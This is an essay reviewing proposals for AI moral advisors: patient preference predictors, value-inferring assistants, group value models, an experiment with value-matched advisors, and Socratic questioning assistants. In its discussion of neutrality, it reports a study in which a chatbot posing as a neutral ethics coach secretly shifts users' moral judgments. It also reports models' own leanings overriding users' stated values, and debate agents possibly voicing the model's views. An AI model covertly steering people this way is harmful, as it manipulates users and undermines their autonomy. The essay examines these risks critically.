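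When the user asked for advice, iSAGE would describe what her choices so far suggest. It might tell her that someone who made those choices values loyalty above money, and so would probably turn down a particular job. It would also say how confident it is and which factors it relied on, so that she could disagree. If it had access to her calendar and email, it could point out where her behavior doesn't match her stated values. Giubilini and his co-authors suggest that it could also forecast how her values will change after a major life event, though they call this highly speculative.

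They based the proposal on evidence that language models can infer people's preferences in other areas, such as investment. They acknowledged that nobody had tested the models for moral guidance or self-knowledge.

### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Researchers have done more testing on the related problem of deciding for someone who can no longer decide for themselves, which the daughter in the care-home example faces with her father. In many countries, the guiding principle for such medical decisions is substituted judgment, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides into a factual claim about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should follow that decision. The father said for years that he wanted to stay at home, but he may never have said what he would want after two falls in one winter.

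In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the Patient Preference Predictor, a statistical aid for predicting an incapacitated patient's treatment preferences. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments, record characteristics such as their age, religion and education, and predict the patient's preference from the answers of similar people. Critics objected that this does not respect the patient's autonomy, because the prediction is not based on the patient's own values and reasons.

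The Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, is a response to that objection. Its developers would fine-tune a language model on the patient's own emails, health records, interviews and other material, ideally with permission he gave while he still could. His family and doctors would consult the model alongside everything else they knew.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the proposal and report that they have not finished a prototype. (One of them, Sinnott-Armstrong, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, as the paper by Keswani and colleagues discloses.) They cite a similar system that other researchers built with different machine-learning methods. It predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, which matched or exceeded typical estimates for human surrogates such as relatives.

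That is promising, but the comparison with relatives does not show that the system learned anything about individuals. If 65% of the people in a test would refuse a treatment, for example, a program that always predicted refusal would be right 65% of the time. A more informative test would measure how much adding a patient's own data improves on the best prediction from population data alone.

Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes and values. The model predicted people's answers about 85% as accurately as they reproduced those answers themselves two weeks later. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that this model had the interview transcripts as input when it answered, whereas a P4 would be fine-tuned on the patient's material. The study's result is therefore weak evidence that a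 P4 would predict well.

Even a model that captured a patient's past preferences perfectly would sometimes be wrong about his present ones. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of end-of-life preferences in which most patients' preferences stayed stable but about 30% changed their minds unpredictably. Relatives face the same problem when they predict what a patient would want. Nobody can check a prediction with a patient who has lost the ability to decide, so Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictions on people who can still say what they would want.

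Marchegiani's main objection is a dilemma. If the father once wrote to his brother that he would rather fall in his own kitchen than be safe in a home, his daughter can read the letter and does not need a model to imitate him. Fine-tuning would also lose useful context, such as when he wrote it and whether he was joking. If he never wrote anything relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing, and the answer may still sound like him. Marchegiani prefers a search tool that finds and quotes relevant passages, gives their dates and sources, and sorts them into those for and against a treatment.

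The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which the father never mentioned care homes but over thirty years complained about hospital routines, refused lifts from neighbours and praised a friend who died at home. None of these details settles the question, but together they are evidence, and a model might combine them better than a tired relative could. Earp and colleagues add that a P4 could cite a particular email as the reason for its prediction, and the family could then evaluate that reason. But the email may have played no part in the prediction, so the family would still need to read it.

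If the P4 gives the daughter only a prediction, her part is close to recommendation acceptance, except that the recommendation is based on her father's values instead of her own. The search tool gives her the evidence and leaves the reasoning to her. This takes longer, and her own wishes can influence how she reads the letters, but she can explain the decision to her brother without relying on a machine's imitation of their father.

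### Past behaviour and present judgment

The best argument for inferring values is that people are often poor judges of their own. They remember their choices in flattering ways, and a close friend may notice a pattern before they do. Giubilini and colleagues argue that people learn at least some of their values by observing what they do rather than by looking inward. Someone who has never ranked her values might recognise them immediately in a list of her past decisions.

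But behaviour reflects much more than values. Giubilini and his co-authors give the example of Alex, who cares about her family but has a new job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects that she visits her parents less often, points out the gap between her values and her conduct, and suggests video calls. It also tells her that family has become less important to her relative to her career over the past year.

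These two messages are hard to reconcile. Alex may still value her family as much as before and be failing to live by her values, or she may now value her career more and be acting largely in line with them. Her calendar fits both explanations, as well as a third, in which her employer sets her hours and she cannot afford to leave. iSAGE could compare the calendar with what she writes, but it would still have to decide whether to rely on her words or her actions.

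Frankfurt distinguishes between the desires that move a person and the desires she wants to be moved by. Alex's past behaviour shows only the first, but she can tell an advisor about the second. For example, a man who has lost his temper with his children for ten years may consult an advisor because he wants to stop. Advice based on what someone like him would probably do would predict his behaviour accurately but wouldn't help him change it.

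iSAGE could also make it harder for a person to change. If it told Alex that she is now a career-minded person, she might accept this and take the next promotion, which would then be further evidence for the description. Giubilini and his co-authors mention self-fulfilling prophecies among the possible objections. They also worry that an environmentalist who learns how far she falls short of her ideals might give up on them.

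The risk is smaller if the system presents its inference as something for the person to correct. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive, a document stating what care someone wants if they become unable to decide. The person would then edit it while still able to. The father could have read such a draft three years ago and crossed out a line about accepting residential care. Editing a draft takes much less effort than writing one from nothing, and it would have added his judgment at the time to the evidence of his past behaviour.

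There is more reason to rely on his past now that he can no longer revise his values in this way, but he may still have wishes. If he seems content during a trial week in the home he used to dread, his daughter has evidence that his letters could not provide. Earp and colleagues agree that a patient's current attitudes deserve attention.

### When the values belong to a group

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call their general method "Artificial Improved Democracy" because it starts from surveys of the public and then corrects people's judgments for common errors. They also suggest combining models of many individuals into a model of a group. They argue that the public pays for public hospitals and so has some right to have its values represented in them. With a group model, a surgeon could learn what the community would choose, as well as what his own earlier choices imply.

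For the pair of patients in the table, 52.9% of the answers in the experiment favoured patient A. A model that followed the majority would give A the kidney every time, although nearly half of the answers favoured B. People often changed their answers to this pair, so Boerstler and colleagues doubt that the majority is a reliable guide to what the group prefers. They also warn that combining people's answers can drown out minority views.

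The decision also depends on how the researchers combine people's models. Suppose three people's models give totals of 0.3, 0.3 and −1.2 for the pair, where a positive number favours patient A. If each person has one vote, A wins two to one. If the researchers average the totals, the result is −0.2 and B gets the kidney, because the third person's preference is much stronger. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that there are several competing methods and that it is unclear which is best.

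A group model also does not necessarily improve on the group's judgment, as Demaree-Cotton and colleagues argue about a proposed system that would learn from ethics committees' past verdicts. A program that detects lung cancer can outperform radiologists because later tests show which patients had cancer. No such test shows which committee was right, so at best the system would learn to emulate the committees. Combining the verdicts of many committees might correct for the failings of any one of them, but the clear cases that committees agree on may be a poor guide to the hard ones.

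The comparison with democracy is also incomplete because voters usually know that they are making a collective decision, and they can campaign and change their votes next time. Someone who answers 60 questions about invented patients has no such knowledge or opportunities unless the researchers provide them. An election also counts misinformed people's votes as cast, whereas the "improved" version replaces their answers with a prediction of what they would say if they knew more. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving participants the missing information and asking them again. In the interviews about kidney allocation, 17 of the 20 people wanted any use of AI to be cautious, and most recommended substantial human oversight.

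A surgeon who follows the group's model has the final say but need not contribute any of his own values. When 99% of answers favour one of two patients, the outcome reflects the public's values, because almost any way of combining people's answers would give the same result. When the answers split 53 to 47, the outcome may depend on the rule for combining them, which the researchers chose and the public never saw.

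## An experiment with advisors built from people's value scores

Knowing someone's values may not be enough to determine what to recommend, though value-input designs assume it is. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a parent who cares most about family and must choose between a promotion and more time with their children. One AI advisor recommends the family time, because being present is how a parent cares for children. Another argues from the same value but recommends the promotion, because the extra money is how the parent will care for them in the long run. A third also recommends the family time, but because turning down the promotion now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later.

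Park and colleagues built three such advisors for each of 121 people in the US and UK. They then asked each person which advisor they would rather consult and which, if any, they would let act for them.

### From a questionnaire to three advisors

Participants first filled in a 21-item version of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person with particular values, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how similar that person was to them. The items cover ten values, including benevolence (care for friends and family), achievement, security and self-direction.

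A value's score is the participant's average rating for that value's items minus their average for all 21 items. For example, someone who averages 5.5 on benevolence, 4 on achievement and 4.5 overall scores +1 for benevolence and −0.5 for achievement. The subtraction corrects for people who rate everything highly, but it can't change which of two values scores higher.

The experiment used eight dilemmas, each between two values that Schwartz's theory treats as opposed. Park and colleagues assumed that a participant's values favoured the option matching whichever of the two values the participant scored higher on. They did not ask participants what they would do themselves.

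One of the eight dilemmas resembles the promotion example, which was only an illustration. Maya has spent months planning her 30th birthday party and is anxious about it. Her best friend, who is burned out and behind on a major presentation for Monday, must decide whether to go to the party or stay home and prepare. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote four replies, so that each option had one argument based on each value.

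| | Argument from benevolence | Argument from achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Maya has always supported you and needs you there | Turning up shows that you can perform under pressure |
| Stay home and prepare | You are too depleted to be warm, and can give her real attention later | The presentation is a major test of your competence |

A participant who scored higher on benevolence saw three of these replies. The full-match advisor recommended going to the party out of care for Maya, while the decision-only advisor recommended going for the sake of the participant's reputation. The value-only advisor recommended staying home out of care for Maya. For a participant who scored higher on achievement, the value-only advisor recommended going to the party to build a reputation. Each advisor followed the same pattern in all eight dilemmas.

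### Why the value-only advisor came first

After reading the three replies to each dilemma, participants picked the advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the value-only advisor 40% of the time, the full-match advisor 31% and the decision-only advisor 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative to the option their values favour, as long as the argument for it starts from something they care about.

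A simpler explanation is that participants ignored the reasons and picked an advisor that recommended what they already wanted to do. Two of the three advisors always recommended the same option, so they would split the choices of participants who wanted it. If participants wanted the option their scores didn't favour 40% of the time, the value-only advisor would get all of those choices, and the other two would share the remaining 60%, or about 30% each. The observed shares were almost exactly these.

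People may well have disagreed with their scores this often. Someone can care more about friends than success in general and still think that this weekend should go to the presentation. When participants explained their overall favourite in their own words, 31 said that it fitted their views. Ten of those 31 had chosen the value-only advisor, which had recommended against their scores every time, though they may have meant that its reasons fitted their views.

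Participants chose the full-match and decision-only advisors about equally often, even though the two gave different reasons for the same recommendation. This also suggests that the reasons mattered little, although the difference between them may have been too small to notice. Separate readers could nearly always tell which value a single reply appealed to, but when they compared two replies that recommended the same option, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3 out of 5.

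A fourth advisor could show whether people care about an advisor's reasons or only about its recommendation. It would recommend the option that the scores didn't favour and argue from the lower-scoring value. If people care about reasons, they should prefer the value-only advisor to this one. Otherwise, the two should split the 40% evenly.

The sample may also have affected the result. Of the 121 participants, 107 put concern for others above personal success and status, so in half the dilemmas the value-only advisor usually gave them an unselfish reason for the more self-interested choice. Its lead was larger in those dilemmas, perhaps because people liked being given such a reason, as when they were told they could stay home for Maya's sake.

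### One value, opposite decisions

Whatever explains the preferences, the replies show that in value-input designs, the system's own judgments can decide the recommendation even when a person has stated their values precisely. Suppose the parent with the promotion gives care for family a weight of 1 and everything else 0. In a weighted sum, each option's total is then the system's score for how well that option cares for the family. If the system gives family time 0.8 and the promotion 0.6, it recommends family time, and if it swaps the scores, it recommends the promotion. Asking the parent for more precise weights would not help, because one value already has all the weight.

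Some of what is missing is factual. The family may be short of money, or the new job may mean travelling every week, and a system could ask about both. The parent's idea of care is harder to fill in because it is partly a moral question. One parent might think that children mainly need someone at home, and another that they need a secure future. If the system doesn't ask, it has to assume an answer. The daughter deciding about her father's care has the same problem if she tells a system only that his welfare comes first, without saying whether that means having fewer falls or living in his own home.

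One could object that a clever writer can connect any value to any decision. Park and colleagues instructed GPT-5.5 to argue for both options from both values, and some arguments, such as going to a birthday party to prove that one performs under pressure, are far-fetched. If the far-fetched arguments were plainly worse, a person's values would still favour one option, and a good advisor would identify that option.

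Another OpenAI model, however, rated the natural arguments only slightly more persuasive than the stretched ones (4.06 versus 4.00 out of 5). Participants also did not favour the full-match advisor, even though it always used natural arguments and the other two always used stretched ones. This doesn't prove that the stretched arguments were equally good, but it suggests that a user would struggle to tell whether a recommendation followed from their values or whether the system had reached it some other way and then found a value to support it.

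Values rule out some options. A parent who cares most about their children has little reason to take a job that means never seeing them. But a value profile may not settle a choice between two reasonable options, and the conflicts in the experiment were unusually clear. When two models sorted a pool of 200 everyday dilemmas for the researchers, one found only 57 that set opposed values against each other, and the other found only 49. Most of the rest involved neighbouring values, such as care for one person and fairness to everyone. People tend to give neighbouring values similar scores, so a questionnaire offers even less guidance on those dilemmas.

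The scores may also depend on when someone fills in the questionnaire. According to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), talking with a language model temporarily shifts people's priorities toward self-focused values.

### What fills the gap

A model's own leanings may shape its advice where the person's input leaves room. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which one language model played a user and pushed toward one value, while the researchers steered the advising model toward the opposite value. Without steering, the three advising models favored self-direction over security and concern for everyone over power. When the user and the steering conflicted, the side that matched the model's unsteered leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 cases.

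This is consistent with the two pushes roughly cancelling out and leaving the original leaning. A real user whose values don't settle a question pushes weakly or not at all, which would give the leaning even more influence. But Liscio and colleagues measured the leanings from the models' internal activity, so their results do not show how often a leaning would change the final recommendation.

More information about the user can make advice reflect their values better. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) gave a small language model the value profiles of 152 people in the US, based on a questionnaire. They used a rank correlation to compare the order of each person's values with how strongly the advice expressed them. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average was 0.13 without a profile and 0.29 with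 the full profile. The best method reached 0.52 by picking the two values most relevant to each question and using extra training to make the model express them. The match was generally weakest for people who put achievement or power first, perhaps because developers train models to be cautious and considerate.

A high score on this test wouldn't show that the person's values had determined the recommendation. Advice to take the promotion and advice to refuse it, both for the children's sake, could express care equally strongly and score the same. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that people are likely to find advice more persuasive when it fits their values. The parent might then accept either recommendation more readily, including the one that depended on an assumption they would have rejected.

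### Consulting, drafting and acting

In the last part of the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants considered six new tasks, such as apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and choosing which job candidates should advance. For each one, they chose which advisor, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act on their behalf, without seeing what any advisor would say about the task. They also read messages from five friends who wanted advice and chose between writing a reply themselves and editing an advisor's draft.

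| Advisor's role | What the person still does | Choices that refused every advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Decides and acts | 12% |
| Draft | Reviews and edits before sending | 27% |
| Act | Nothing after choosing the advisor | 38% |

Among people who chose an advisor, preferences shifted about 13 percentage points from the value-only advisor toward the full-match advisor. Park and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to an advisor's decisions when it may act for them. But no advisor had a reliable lead in any of the three roles, and when the advisor would act, each received 32% to 34% of the choices.

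The simpler explanation for the first result also predicts this. Participants had no replies to read for the new tasks, so they could no longer pick the advisor that recommended what they wanted. The value-only advisor would lose its advantage, and the three advisors would end up roughly level.

The rise in refusals is stronger evidence. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so the increase from 12% to 38% must come from the role. The drafting figure is harder to compare because it comes from different situations. People whose scores showed a clearer preference between the competing values also refused more often. The third with the clearest preferences refused a draft 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. The people whose scores would give a value-input system the most information were the least willing to let it write for them.

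Still, in 62% of choices, people would have let an advisor act after seeing it answer eight dilemmas in a few sentences each. The tasks were hypothetical, so a bad apology, for example, would never have reached a real friend. The experiment recorded which advisors people preferred, but not what they decided after hearing advice.

People can already buy software that acts for them, such as OpenAI's Dots, agents that can send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, having previously required a $100 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). This doesn't contradict the 38%, because subscribers have chosen to pay for the service, and ordering groceries is much less personal than apologising to a friend.

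Participants in the experiment considered permission for one task at a time, whereas connecting an email account can give an agent access for many tasks at once. Someone might connect their account to get rid of newsletters without ever considering whether the agent should also reply to a hurt friend.

### Letting users correct the system

If a system has to fill gaps in people's values, those people need a way to see and change what it assumed. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 researchers who used language models in their work to imagine such controls. Their ideas, which were sketches rather than working tools, included sliders for trade-offs between values, a way to mark a response as valid or invalid, and a way to rewind a conversation that had gone wrong.

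In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website of the same name, where people have used AI agents to take part in debates for them. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and uses the notes to write opinions and rank proposed statements, often while the user is away. The user can edit the notes, opinions and rankings at any time. A weekly email tells the user about an action by the agent that may have misrepresented them.

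Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. Like the Polish clerks' low override rate, this doesn't show whether anyone checked the opinions, but there is some reason to suspect few did. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, but opinions varied more when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. Low and colleagues think the opinions may have reflected the model's own views, though similar wording can also hide real differences of opinion.

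Asking about each topic takes up the time the agent was supposed to save. Correcting the notes is quicker but changes only what the agent writes from then on. The user still has to find and correct its earlier opinions one by one, and an agent that joins more debates leaves more opinions to check.

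## A Socratic assistant that questions the user's values

Lara and Deckers proposed Socratic enhancement as an alternative to value-input designs. The assistant starts from the person's own answer to a moral problem and questions the values behind it. A year later, Lara expanded the idea and named the assistant SocrAI.

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates compares himself to a midwife because he helps other people give birth to ideas and has no wisdom of his own to offer. Lara and Deckers borrow the comparison but not Plato's theory that people already carry the right ideas from previous lives. They expect users to reach judgments that are new to them and have survived some testing.

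### How the questioning would work

The user begins with a tentative answer. The assistant then looks for weaknesses in it.

The assistant checks the facts the user relies on, because a moral judgment that rests on a false belief should be reconsidered, even if no fact could prove the judgment right. It also asks what the user means by words such as "person" or "guilt", because their meaning can change during an argument. It looks for fallacies and for principles that conflict. For example, if a user defended one action because it makes the most people happy and another because it respects a person whatever the consequences, the assistant would ask when each principle applies.

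Valid arguments can still lead to foolish conclusions, so the assistant would explain what the main moral theories imply about the issue and point out when the user's view differs sharply from common sense or the law. Like Savulescu and Maslen's advisor, it would also warn users who are too tired, hungry or distracted to decide well. Lara later added virtual reality to let users see the problem from other people's positions.

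After each challenge, users can defend or revise their answer, and they make the final decision. The assistant can then suggest how to carry it out.

Several of these tests match tests in *Procedural Moral Enhancement* (Schaefer and Savulescu, 2016), which builds on Rawls's early work. But Schaefer and Savulescu wanted judges, officials and ethics committees to make correct moral judgments more reliably, while Lara mainly wants people to decide for themselves. These aims can conflict, because a judge who always copied a wiser colleague would be reliable but would not be deciding for herself.

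Lara and Deckers also drew on older teaching software. One program presented the real case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who wanted his doctors to stop treating him. As students heard from Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother, the program repeatedly asked them whether to grant his wish.

When Lara described SocrAI in 2021, he suggested building it on technology such as the early language model GPT-3 and IBM's Project Debater. He thought conversation with a machine was still slow and sometimes ineffective compared with conversation with a human teacher. Today's chatbots can easily hold this kind of conversation if instructed to, so the objections to the design now matter more than whether it can be built.

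### An invented dialogue about a loan

In this invented dialogue, Tom's sister Ruth has asked to borrow £2,000 because she is behind on rent and her landlord is threatening to evict her. Tom tells the assistant he will refuse because he thinks adults should live with the consequences of their choices.

The assistant asks which of Ruth's choices put her behind. Tom says she has always been careless with money. When the assistant asks what happened this time, he realises he doesn't know. He phones Ruth and learns that her employer cut her hours in March.

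The assistant asks, "Is that a consequence of her choices?" Tom says no, that was bad luck, but she chose a flat she could barely afford, so he still doesn't see why he should pay for it.

Last year he mentioned that when his café failed, his parents paid £5,000 of his debts so that he could keep his house. The assistant reminds him of this and asks whether they should have refused, since opening the café had been his choice.

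Tom says they were right to help. He decides that people should bear the consequences of their mistakes, but shouldn't lose their homes over them. He lends Ruth £1,200, which her landlord will accept for now, and asks her to look for a cheaper flat.

| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| First answer: refuse | Tom |
| First value: adults should live with the consequences of their choices | Tom |
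| Question about what happened this time | Assistant |
| News of the cut in hours | Ruth |
| Question of whether the cut was a consequence of her choices | Assistant |
| Judgment that it was bad luck | Tom |
| Comparison with the café | Assistant, using what Tom had told it |
| Judgment that his parents were right to help | Tom |
| Revised value: people should pay for their mistakes, but not with their homes | Tom |
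| Final decision: lend £1,200 | Tom |

An advisor that worked from Tom's first value would probably have told him to refuse. The Socratic assistant led him to a different value and a different decision, although he made every moral judgment in the table himself.

### Education, participation and neutrality

Lara expects SocrAI to increase autonomy because it educates users, makes them participate fully and stays neutral about substantive values.

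The educational aim is for Tom to need the assistant less over time. After enough conversations, he should think to ask what happened instead of assuming that someone was careless. Lara argues that, compared with a human teacher using the same method, SocrAI would be available at any hour, never tire, and suit people too shy or irritable to argue with a teacher. But a company that charges for the assistant has little reason to want its customers to stop needing it.

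Participation matters partly because people give more credit for achievements that took effort. In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024) imagine two women who want to become better people. Alison works on her character for years, while Beth takes a pill that instantly gives her the same character. Beth's improvement may deserve less praise because it took her no effort. Gordon and colleagues argue that this objection has much less force against a Socratic assistant, because nobody can improve by using one without making an effort.

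The difference is one of degree, though. Tom did some hard thinking about his parents' help, but the assistant had already found the comparison that made his view look doubtful, which is often the hardest part.

Lara uses "neutrality" to mean that the assistant would hold users only to standards of reasoning, such as consistency, clear concepts and true premises. It would not favour substantive values, such as loyalty to family or the greatest happiness. He would not give it a human or animal form, or let it imitate human or animal emotions, so that it does not influence people through their feelings.

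Such an assistant might train people to argue skilfully for anything. Lara replies that the standards are stricter than they look and that many widely accepted moral positions would fail them. Several incompatible positions would still pass, which he welcomes because people can't choose their own values without real alternatives. *Limitations of Computational Morality* similarly considers it an advantage that reflective equilibrium requires no moral stance. But it also argues that nobody can say whether AI improves people morally without first settling what moral competence is.

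### Whether the questions are neutral

The café comparison showed Tom that two of his views conflicted. He thought adults should live with the consequences of their choices, but also that his parents had been right to rescue him from the consequences of his. He could have resolved the conflict by giving up either view.

The assistant asked whether his parents should have refused, which made it natural for him to defend them and revise his principle. If it had asked whether he ought to pay them back, he might have decided that he should never have taken the money, sent his parents a cheque and refused Ruth with a clearer conscience. Both outcomes are equally logical, because logic requires a person with conflicting beliefs to give up at least one of them but does not determine which.

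The assistant also chose which conflict to raise. It could have asked why Tom would help Ruth but not a stranger in worse trouble, or why he said he was short of money the same week he booked a holiday. Most people hold more conflicting views than one conversation can cover, so any assistant has to choose among them.

A designer could exploit this. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to discuss an immoral event with people as an ethics coach "with neutral position", while secretly pushing their ratings of the event up or down. To raise a low rating, it was supposed to use questions and comparisons to bring up matters such as irreversible harm, without judging the user. Users would have had difficulty telling this coach from an honest one.

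Lara replies that SocrAI has no conclusion to steer people toward. He even wants it to learn from experience which ways of questioning work. For example, it might learn that a user becomes more precise when allowed to finish a vague argument instead of being corrected at once. He considers this safe because the assistant's only objective is a better argument.

That depends on how the system measures a better argument. If it counts how often users revise their views, it will learn to ask the questions that make people give in, whether or not they were wrong. This would be close to the hypernudging Lara criticises in other designs. He has since accepted that an assistant would manipulate people if it subtly framed its questions to push them toward doubt, because they would notice too late to resist.

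A more open assistant could list the conflicts it found, describe ways to resolve each one and let the user choose where to start. Researchers could also measure how much the choice of question affects decisions. Suppose they gave many people Tom's problem and randomly assigned the first question. If 60% lent the money when the café came up first and 35% when the holiday did, the choice of first question would have changed the decision of at least a quarter of them. Perfect neutrality is too much to ask, since a human teacher's choice of questions would have some effect too, but designers could look for large effects and reduce them.

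### Consistency and empathy as values

Even if its questions were perfectly balanced, the assistant would favour people who value consistency. Lara openly describes his standards as procedural values. Volkman and Gabriels, who criticise him on other grounds, also think that wanting people to be consistent and well informed is a deliberately minimal commitment. It is hard to see how anyone could reason with an assistant while being content to contradict themselves.

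This supports a ban on contradictions, but Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to press users for an ultimate criterion that makes all their moral judgments coherent. Tom might value both loyalty and fairness, and weigh them afresh each time they conflict. He would not be contradicting himself, and some philosophers think good moral judgment consists of this kind of weighing. An assistant that treated his lack of an ultimate criterion as a defect would be taking sides in a long-running dispute.

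Lara anticipates a similar objection about empathy. He distinguishes compassion, which includes wanting other people not to suffer, from cognitive empathy, which is only the ability to work out what they think and feel. SocrAI would train cognitive empathy. Tom might put on a virtual reality headset, experience an eviction as a tenant does, and draw his own conclusions. Lara warns that charities already use virtual reality to provoke compassion, which can be biased and easy to manipulate.

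The distinction helps because how Ruth feels about losing her home is a fact that Tom should know. But somebody has to decide whose experience he sees. The landlord might need the rent to pay for his own mother's care. Spending an hour as the landlord could give Tom a different impression.

Lara's reason for including empathy is also less neutral than the technique. He holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that considers everyone's interests equally. Many people think they owe more to a sister than to a stranger, and have no wish to justify this impersonally. (Defenders of equal consideration can reply that a world in which siblings look after each other is better for everyone, but that is already a substantive moral argument.)

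In a footnote, Lara goes further and suggests modelling the assistant partly on the ancient Stoics' ideal wise person, so that it can show users when their mistakes come from "an excessively materialistic and self-centred outlook". To do this, the assistant would need some view of how self-centred a person may be. Lara's SocrAI is therefore not fully neutral, although it leaves users much more freedom than an advisor with a built-in moral theory would.

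### Users who find it unpleasant

Lara concedes that SocrAI's questions will often be unpleasant, confuse users and make many of them abandon what they believed. Socrates often annoyed people too, and Lara cites two examples. Euthyphro says he is in a hurry and leaves after all his definitions of piety have failed, and Protagoras puts off the rest of his discussion to another day.

He thinks a good design could reduce the discomfort. People resent a questioner who wants to expose their ignorance, but they may accept one who is plainly trying to help them think. They also need enough time. Since SocrAI has no doctrine, they need not fear being led to one, although they can rely on this only to the extent that SocrAI is neutral. Some users may find examining their lives satisfying enough to make up for the remaining discomfort.

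Lara accepts that only people who share something of Socrates's belief in examining one's life will want to take part. This is a serious limitation. He and Deckers began by complaining that older methods of moral improvement had failed to end lying, corruption and racism, but corrupt or racist people do not seem especially likely to ask software to find the flaws in their reasons.

*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026), which compares personas for AI moral assistants, found that a Socratic persona was stronger in some areas than others. It recommends that assistants normally act as an example of virtue, question people's values only when asked to, and then return to the gentler persona to reduce the risk of "emotional disconnection". This would probably keep more users, but it relies on them to notice when their values need questioning, and they are least likely to notice when they feel sure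 of the answer.

Sometimes a person is right to stop answering questions. The daughter who has been awake since three with her confused father may need sleep more. SocrAI's warnings about tiredness would be useful to her if it also stopped questioning her.

### Better reasons and the will to act on them

Tom could conclude that he ought to lend the money and still never send it. Lara and Deckers admit that their assistant would mainly correct mistakes in reasoning, and that strong emotions or a weak will could keep people from acting on their conclusions. This is also a problem for the claim about autonomy, because Lara's idea of self-determination includes the resolve and self-control to act on one's values.

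He replies that a convincing argument can change what people want. The argument should motivate them more if they worked to reach its conclusion and regard that conclusion as their own. Taking another person's perspective in virtual reality may also make that person's interests harder to ignore. These psychological predictions are reasonable, but confirming them would take experiments.

Another of Lara's replies undermines his proposal. He expects SocrAI to motivate people more than a human teacher would, because people believe that machines lack many human failings and so find their observations more reliable. But if Tom takes the café question more seriously because it came from a machine, he is partly deferring to the machine, and the dialogue was supposed to replace that kind of trust with his own judgment. Lara would let users pause at any point to ask where the assistant's information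 came from and how authoritative the source is. This would help Tom check a claim about eviction law, but he can't settle whether the café is a fair comparison by checking a source.

### Several interlocutors with declared views

Volkman and Gabriels agree with Lara that people need a discussion partner more than answers, but they think his Socrates is too bland. The real Socrates had opinions and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They doubt that anyone gains much moral insight from a procedure that a clever adolescent could apply.

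They also think designers face a dilemma. A neutral assistant can make people more consistent, but it does little for someone who starts with bad values. If designers build in better values, users who disagree with those values can only obey the assistant or ignore it, and for those users it comes close to exhaustive enhancement.

Volkman and Gabriels would instead build several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition. A virtual Epictetus could argue with a virtual Confucius, more modern thinkers and the user. They compare the transcript to a book that keeps writing itself, with the user as co-author and editor. Each mentor would have a declared point of view, and the system's neutrality would come from the range of mentors. Developers could add one mentor at a time. As early evidence of feasibility, they cite a version of GPT-3 trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.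 Experts often mistook its output for his writing.

A Stoic mentor might ask Tom why he lets Ruth's habits, which he cannot control, make him angry. A Confucian mentor might begin with what brothers and sisters owe each other, and a utilitarian one might ask whether £1,200 would do more good elsewhere. Tom would know roughly what each was likely to overlook, but he could not correct for what was overlooked by an assistant that called itself neutral and happened to ask about his café.

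Volkman and Gabriels accept the objection that many disagreeing philosophers make the decision harder, but they say this is the philosopher's proper role, since people become wiser by struggling with the questions. This suits someone with time to think better than it suits Tom, whose sister may be evicted on Friday.

Somebody still has to choose which traditions to include and who speaks for them. Tom might consult only the mentor he expects to agree with him, like Sartre's young man choosing his priest. If all the mentors run on the same language model, their agreement may reflect the model's leanings more than the wisdom of several traditions. Even so, declaring each mentor's viewpoint seems to protect users from steering better than promising neutrality does, because users who know an advisor's bias can correct for it.

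### Advisors that inspire and advisors that act as authorities

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai support the Socratic design but explain its advantage differently. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Paul Grice, Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who then believes it because she trusts him, or he can point to the window so that she sees it herself. He acts as an authority if he tells her, and inspires her to find out if he points. If Sonja later discovers that Rahij is a habitual liar, she has a reason to doubt what he told her but not what she saw.

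They argue that moral advisors should help people see the answer for themselves, as Rahij does by pointing to the window. People would then gain the moral understanding that, according to Hills, those who defer to others lack.

What the user does with the advice therefore matters more than whether it is phrased as a question. A diner may hear "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" as an instruction. But a statement that steak is the right choice because it will give him the most pleasure can prompt him to question his values. It spells out a reason that many people act on without admitting it, and he may find that reason weak.

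Unlike deference, inspiration also does not require a reliable source. Rahij often jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Similarly, a chatbot with poor moral judgment could still ask Tom a useful question, as long as he judges the answer himself.

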